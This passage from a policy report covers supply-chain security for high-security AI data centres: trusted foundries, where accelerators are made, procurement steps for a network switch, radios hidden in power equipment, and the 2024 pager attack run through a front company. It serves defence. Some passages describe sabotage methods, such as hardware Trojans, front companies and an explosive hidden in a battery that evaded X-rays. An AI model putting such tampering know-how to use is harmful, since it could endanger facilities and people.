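Trusted Foundry is still running. In 2023, GlobalFoundries won its third consecutive ten-year contract, worth $17.3 million at first and up to $3.1 billion in total (GlobalFoundries, 2023). A one-year order in April 2026 for its factory in Essex Junction, Vermont, was worth up to $26.5 million, according to the contracts database HigherGov (2026). That amount would buy about 880 accelerators at the $30,000 per chip assumed earlier.

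The Department of Defense's *Assured Access to Trusted Microelectronics* (2025) now lets the department's branches use accredited suppliers, data-based checks ("evidence-based assurance") or another method that the branch's head approves. The branches must still buy custom chips from accredited suppliers when such suppliers are available.

In August 2026 the NSA published two reports on protecting custom chips in its *DoD Microelectronics Guidance*. According to Rambus, which sells chip security technology, the reports say military programmes should add checks wherever part of the work falls outside the accredited process. But the guidance mainly covers chips with a single die and largely excludes packages with several dies, such as modern accelerators.

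Intel offers a newer route. It has finished RAMP-C, a Pentagon programme that took defence companies from design tools to prototypes on 18A, Intel's most advanced process when the programme ended. Intel presents this as preparation for Secure Enclave, a scheme to make chips for the military at its American factories. This could close much of the technology gap, though the commercial case is less clear. Fortune (2024) cites a National Academies report which found that companies in the trusted foundry programme often struggled to meet the Pentagon's requirements or earn a return on its orders.

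### What a trusted factory could make for an AI facility

A 12 nm factory could make an accelerator, but a very outdated one. Nvidia's V100, released in 2017, used a 12 nm process and gives a rough idea of the performance. By Nvidia's figures, it carries out up to 125 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and draws 300 watts. A Blackwell B200 carries out about 2,250 trillion and draws 1,000 watts.

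2,250 / 125 = 18 old chips to match one new one

18 × 300 W = 5,400 W

A developer would therefore need 18 times as many chips, more than five times the electricity, and a much larger network to connect the chips. These requirements rule out frontier training but might be acceptable for a small model that handles exceptionally sensitive work.

An older trusted factory is better suited to making the simple parts that guard the accelerators, such as encryption devices, format checkers and the hardware that limits outgoing data. Accredited companies could handle every stage of producing these chips, from design to packaging.

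### Where accelerators come from

The companies that design the leading accelerators are mostly American, but production depends on factories in East Asia. Taiwan's TSMC makes the main dies for Nvidia and most of its rivals.

| Stage | Main locations | Alternatives | American production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the finest circuit patterns | Netherlands | None; ASML is the only maker | Some components |
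| Main accelerator dies | Taiwan | Samsung or Intel, after a long redesign | First Blackwell wafer from TSMC's Arizona factory in October 2025 |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea, Taiwan, Japan | Three makers: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | Planned in Idaho and Indiana |
| Joining dies and memory in one package | Mainly Taiwan | Few at this scale | Amkor's Arizona plant, planned for 2028 |
| Insulating film for the package base | Japan | Hardly any; Ajinomoto dominates | Negligible |
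| Circuit boards | China, Taiwan, South-East Asia | Many | Small share |
| Server and rack assembly | Taiwan, Mexico, United States | Many | Plants in Texas and elsewhere |

Only the lithography machines have no alternative supplier. But once an accelerator design is finished, the buyer is just as dependent on TSMC, because moving the design to another company's process means redoing much of the layout and testing. A shortage of insulating film could stop production, but the film is a poor place for a back door because it contains no circuits. Memory is also a bottleneck, and it could hide a back door because the bottom die of a memory stack contains logic.

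Large subsidies are slowly changing where chips are made. Congress provided $39 billion for chip factories and equipment in 2022, and GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026) counts 49 projects at 24 companies. So far, American production mostly covers the stages before and after packaging. When TSMC made the first Blackwell wafer in Arizona, it still relied on Taiwan for the advanced packaging. A die could cross the Pacific to be joined to its memory, then cross back to reach a server plant in Texas.

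If Coleman's panel is right about the risks, wafer fabrication is among the stages least vulnerable to tampering and packaging is among the most, yet the United States has brought fabrication back first. A domestic packaging plant would therefore reduce the risk of tampering more than another wafer factory would, even if the wafer factory added more to the chip supply.

### A buyer's sequence for one network switch

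An AI company can decide how it buys hardware, even though it can't choose where most of it comes from. The SL5 draft relies on NIST SP 800-161, a general guide, for most of its supply-chain controls. The guide lists practices for a whole organisation, but its advice is easier to use when arranged as a sequence of steps for a single product, such as a switch that connects racks inside a Weight Enclave.

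The buyer starts by ranking the switch by what it could do if compromised. If traffic between accelerators is unencrypted, the switch can read parts of the weights and change intermediate results, so it belongs in the top category. If the accelerators encrypt and authenticate their traffic, a compromised switch can only delay or drop messages and record their timing. The ranking can therefore lead to a design change that costs less than years of inspections.

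Sub-suppliers are hard to identify because the company named on a switch may have bought the switching chip from a second firm and the BMC software from a third, and hired a fourth to assemble it. A switch with 64 ports may also hold 64 optical modules, which turn electrical signals into light. Each module has a small controller with its own firmware, and several of the largest module makers are Chinese.

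The contract should then fix the hardware revision and require notice before the maker substitutes any part. It should also entitle the buyer to visit the factory and to receive fingerprints of the genuine firmware separately from the switches. How many of these terms a buyer can get depends on the market. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) warns that buyers have little leverage because so few companies make the key AI hardware. Buyers have more leverage over a switch maker than over Nvidia.

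| Step | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Rank by criticality | A dangerous part that the buyer had treated as routine | Any actual tampering |
| Identify sub-suppliers | A banned or unknown firm behind a familiar brand | A trusted firm with a disloyal employee; a false name |
| Write contract terms | Unannounced changes of parts or firmware, if the maker is honest | Changes that the maker hides or does not know about |
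| Control shipping | A broken seal, a detour or a missing day | Tampering before the seal went on |
| Inspect on arrival | An added component; altered firmware in a flash chip | A Trojan inside the switching chip |
| Hold spares and control repairs | A targeted replacement, because no new parts need to come in | Anything already in the original delivery |

Shipping control works best when the supplier doesn't know which switches will go to the secret facility. The buyer can order for several sites at once, collect the switches with its own drivers and choose at random which ones go into the enclave. An attacker must then tamper with many switches to be sure that one reaches the enclave, and each altered switch increases the chance of discovery.

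Spares are a matter of arithmetic. If the facility has 400 switches and 3% fail each year, it will need about 60 replacements over five years:

400 × 0.03 × 5 = 60

The number of failures varies by chance, so a stock of 75 spare switches would leave about a 3% risk of running out. The buyer should order the spares with the original switches, inspect them the same way and keep them under guard. Repairs should happen on site, and a repaired switch should be inspected again.

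No step in the table deals with a Trojan in the switching chip. Destroying sample chips to image them would help if the maker had altered every chip and the buyer could get the layout, which is unlikely. The buyer therefore has to return to the design and encrypt the traffic before it reaches the switch.

### Power and cooling equipment

The equipment that keeps the racks running gets much less attention, although it also contains computers. Power meters, backup batteries, pumps and chillers have controllers that technicians often expect to access remotely. Some of this equipment is outdoors, where the shielded walls don't block radio signals.

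In May 2025 Reuters reported that American experts had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese-made solar inverters, which convert direct current into the alternating current that the grid uses. They had also found such devices, including cellular radios, in batteries from several Chinese suppliers. Reuters relied on two unnamed people and did not say how many units the experts had examined or who made them. In August the Federal Highway Administration also warned of undocumented cellular radios in certain foreign-made inverters and battery systems, which power roadside equipment.

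These findings do not prove sabotage. Manufacturers put cellular modems in inverters for maintenance, and a manufacturer might fit the same board in every version but describe it only in some manuals. But the danger does not depend on why the modems were installed. In November 2024 someone in China remotely disabled inverters in the United States during what Reuters described as a commercial dispute between two suppliers. Backup power systems in data centres also contain inverters, and anyone who can turn them off can halt a training run without getting near the accelerators.

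Cooling leaves little time to react. Suppose a rack draws 120 kilowatts and the water in its part of the cooling loop weighs 100 kilograms. If the flow of cold water stops, the time for that water to warm by 30°C is

(100 kg × 4,200 J/kg°C × 30°C) / 120,000 W = 105 seconds

The accelerators should slow down and then shut off before they are damaged, unless someone has also tampered with their firmware. The owner would lose time and perhaps some unsaved work.

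An owner can buy simpler equipment with no communication functions, or remove the modem from equipment that has one. Staff can run each unit in a shielded room and listen for transmissions, although a radio that waits for a command may stay silent. Mechanical safety valves and thermostats work without software, so they give protection even if every controller is compromised. Staff should be able to run pumps and switch power sources by hand.

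### How a front company defeats paperwork

Buyers often rely on certificates of origin and a brand's reputation. On 17 September 2024, thousands of pagers belonging to members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, exploded almost at once because Israel had hidden explosives inside the batteries. The blasts killed at least 12 people, including two children, and injured almost 3,000.

The pagers carried the brand of Gold Apollo, a real Taiwanese company. Gold Apollo said it had licensed its name to BAC Consulting, a Budapest firm, and that BAC was responsible for designing and making the pagers. Hungary's government said BAC was a trading intermediary with no factory in the country. The New York Times, citing intelligence officers, reported that BAC was an Israeli front that also took ordinary clients, and that at least two other shell companies hid the people behind it.

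A careful buyer checking the paperwork would have found a registered European company, a genuine brand and a real licence, none of which showed who had built the pagers. Cryptographic component certificates would not have solved the problem either, because the front company could have signed an accurate parts list that described the battery only as a battery.

The attackers also prepared for inspection. Reuters later reported that they had created web shops and online posts to make the unfamiliar battery look like an established product. The explosive was a thin sheet between two battery cells, and its detonator contained no metal, so it did not show up on X-rays. Hezbollah put pagers through airport scanners and found nothing. Its members noticed that the battery drained faster than expected but apparently did not treat this as a security concern. Cutting open one battery to find out why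 it stored so little energy might have revealed that the shipment had been sabotaged.

An AI company is better placed than Hezbollah because it can deal directly with large manufacturers and visit their factories. It is more exposed when it buys on the secondary market. A broker who offers scarce accelerators at short notice, or a spare part that the maker no longer sells, could be the equivalent of the firm in Budapest. The buyer should trace payments and shipments back to a factory that someone has visited, and refuse the part if they can be traced only to an office.

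### Rules in force and in draft

America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, called for new technical standards for high-security AI data centres. NIST has taken up part of that work. As of the end of 2026, however, the legally binding rules mostly cover government purchases.

| Rule or document | Status | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| AI Action Plan | Policy since July 2025 | No company |
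| 2026 defence act | Law since December 2025 | The Pentagon; contractors once the terms are in their contracts |
| Ban on Huawei and ZTE equipment | In force | Federal agencies and companies that contract with them |
| Ban on products with chips from SMIC, YMTC or CXMT | Law; takes effect in December 2027 | Federal agencies and their suppliers |
| Covered List of the communications regulator, the FCC | In force | Anyone seeking approval for new listed equipment |
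| NIST SP 800-161 | Final guidance | Contractors whose contracts require it |
| NIST SP 800-239 | Draft of July 2026 | Nobody |
| CAISI framework | In development | Nobody |
| RAND's SL3 standard and the SL5 draft | Private proposals | Nobody |

The 2026 defence act comes closest to an enforceable standard for AI security. It requires the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI systems it buys, covering theft, tampering, supply chains and staff, and to build that framework into contract rules. The framework would not affect developers with no military contracts.

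Because the purchasing bans name companies, they are clear and enforceable, but they are also easy to evade with a front company and don't protect against an implant in equipment from a permitted one. The Huawei ban also keeps agencies from contracting with companies that rely on the banned equipment, even in work unrelated to the contract, so it influences what an AI developer installs in its own buildings.

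SP 800-239, the draft by Guo and Tomlinson, was open for comment until 25 September 2026. Its recommendations concern the computing environment and include stronger monitoring, hardware roots of trust and human approval for critical actions. It leaves supply chains, buildings, power and cooling to a separate project, so it offers little guidance on buying servers for an air-gapped facility.

CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation within NIST, is working on a broader framework. The programme for a July 2026 workshop, published by NIST (2026), lists a talk by Tomlinson on this framework and other talks on RAND's SL3 standard and the SL5 draft. Because the same people are discussing the public and private versions together, the two are more likely to be compatible.

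Voluntary documents can become binding later. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, points out that federal contracts already require the controls in SP 800-53 and, in some cases, SP 800-161. The firm, which earns money by helping companies comment on such drafts, expects that SP 800-239 may also become a contract requirement.

### Governments and private standards

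Only a state can provide some of what SL5 requires. A company cannot grant security clearances, search a foreign agent's house, or order customs officers to protect a shipment. It also has no spies to tell it that a hostile intelligence service has recruited someone at a packaging plant. In its 2024 report, RAND expected companies to need this kind of help to reach the top level.

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), another RAND report, compares four ways of making developers improve their security. It draws on seven existing schemes in American industries, including nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and on interviews with experts.

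| Approach | Security | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by government | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for sales to government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by industry | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

These ratings are judgements about schemes that do not yet exist, but they fit the motives of those involved. Companies in a voluntary scheme will be tempted to leave if the rules become expensive, so its organisers will be tempted to keep the rules cheap. Private standards can also be products. TIA's *Securing AI Data Centers with Integrated Standards* recommends three standards that TIA itself promotes.

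The private side has better arguments on speed and technical knowledge. The Foundation for American Innovation found that the common security standards were not designed for AI training, and that developers must either treat their sites as ordinary data centres or improvise. It recommends adapting SP 800-53, as the SL5 draft does. The Pentagon took years to produce rules for custom chips, while Nvidia releases a new generation of accelerators every year or two. A compulsory standard that named particular features could be out of date before anyone built a facility to meet it.

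Trusted Foundry also suggests that government authority is not enough. The Pentagon had money, legal powers and thousands of people with clearances, but its trusted factory still fell several generations behind because the government was too small a customer. AI companies are among the largest customers for advanced chips. If several of them made the same demands, they could press TSMC and its packaging partners for production records. Coleman's panel considered these records essential, but the Pentagon had no power to compel the companies to provide them.

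The most workable division of labor is for companies to write the technical requirements and use their purchasing power to get them into supply contracts, while the government provides vetting, intelligence and independent inspectors. Companies should not also control certification, which the SL5 draft leaves to them. Government help has a further drawback for buyers outside the United States, because the agency best able to warn them of tampered shipments is the NSA, which has tampered with shipments itself.
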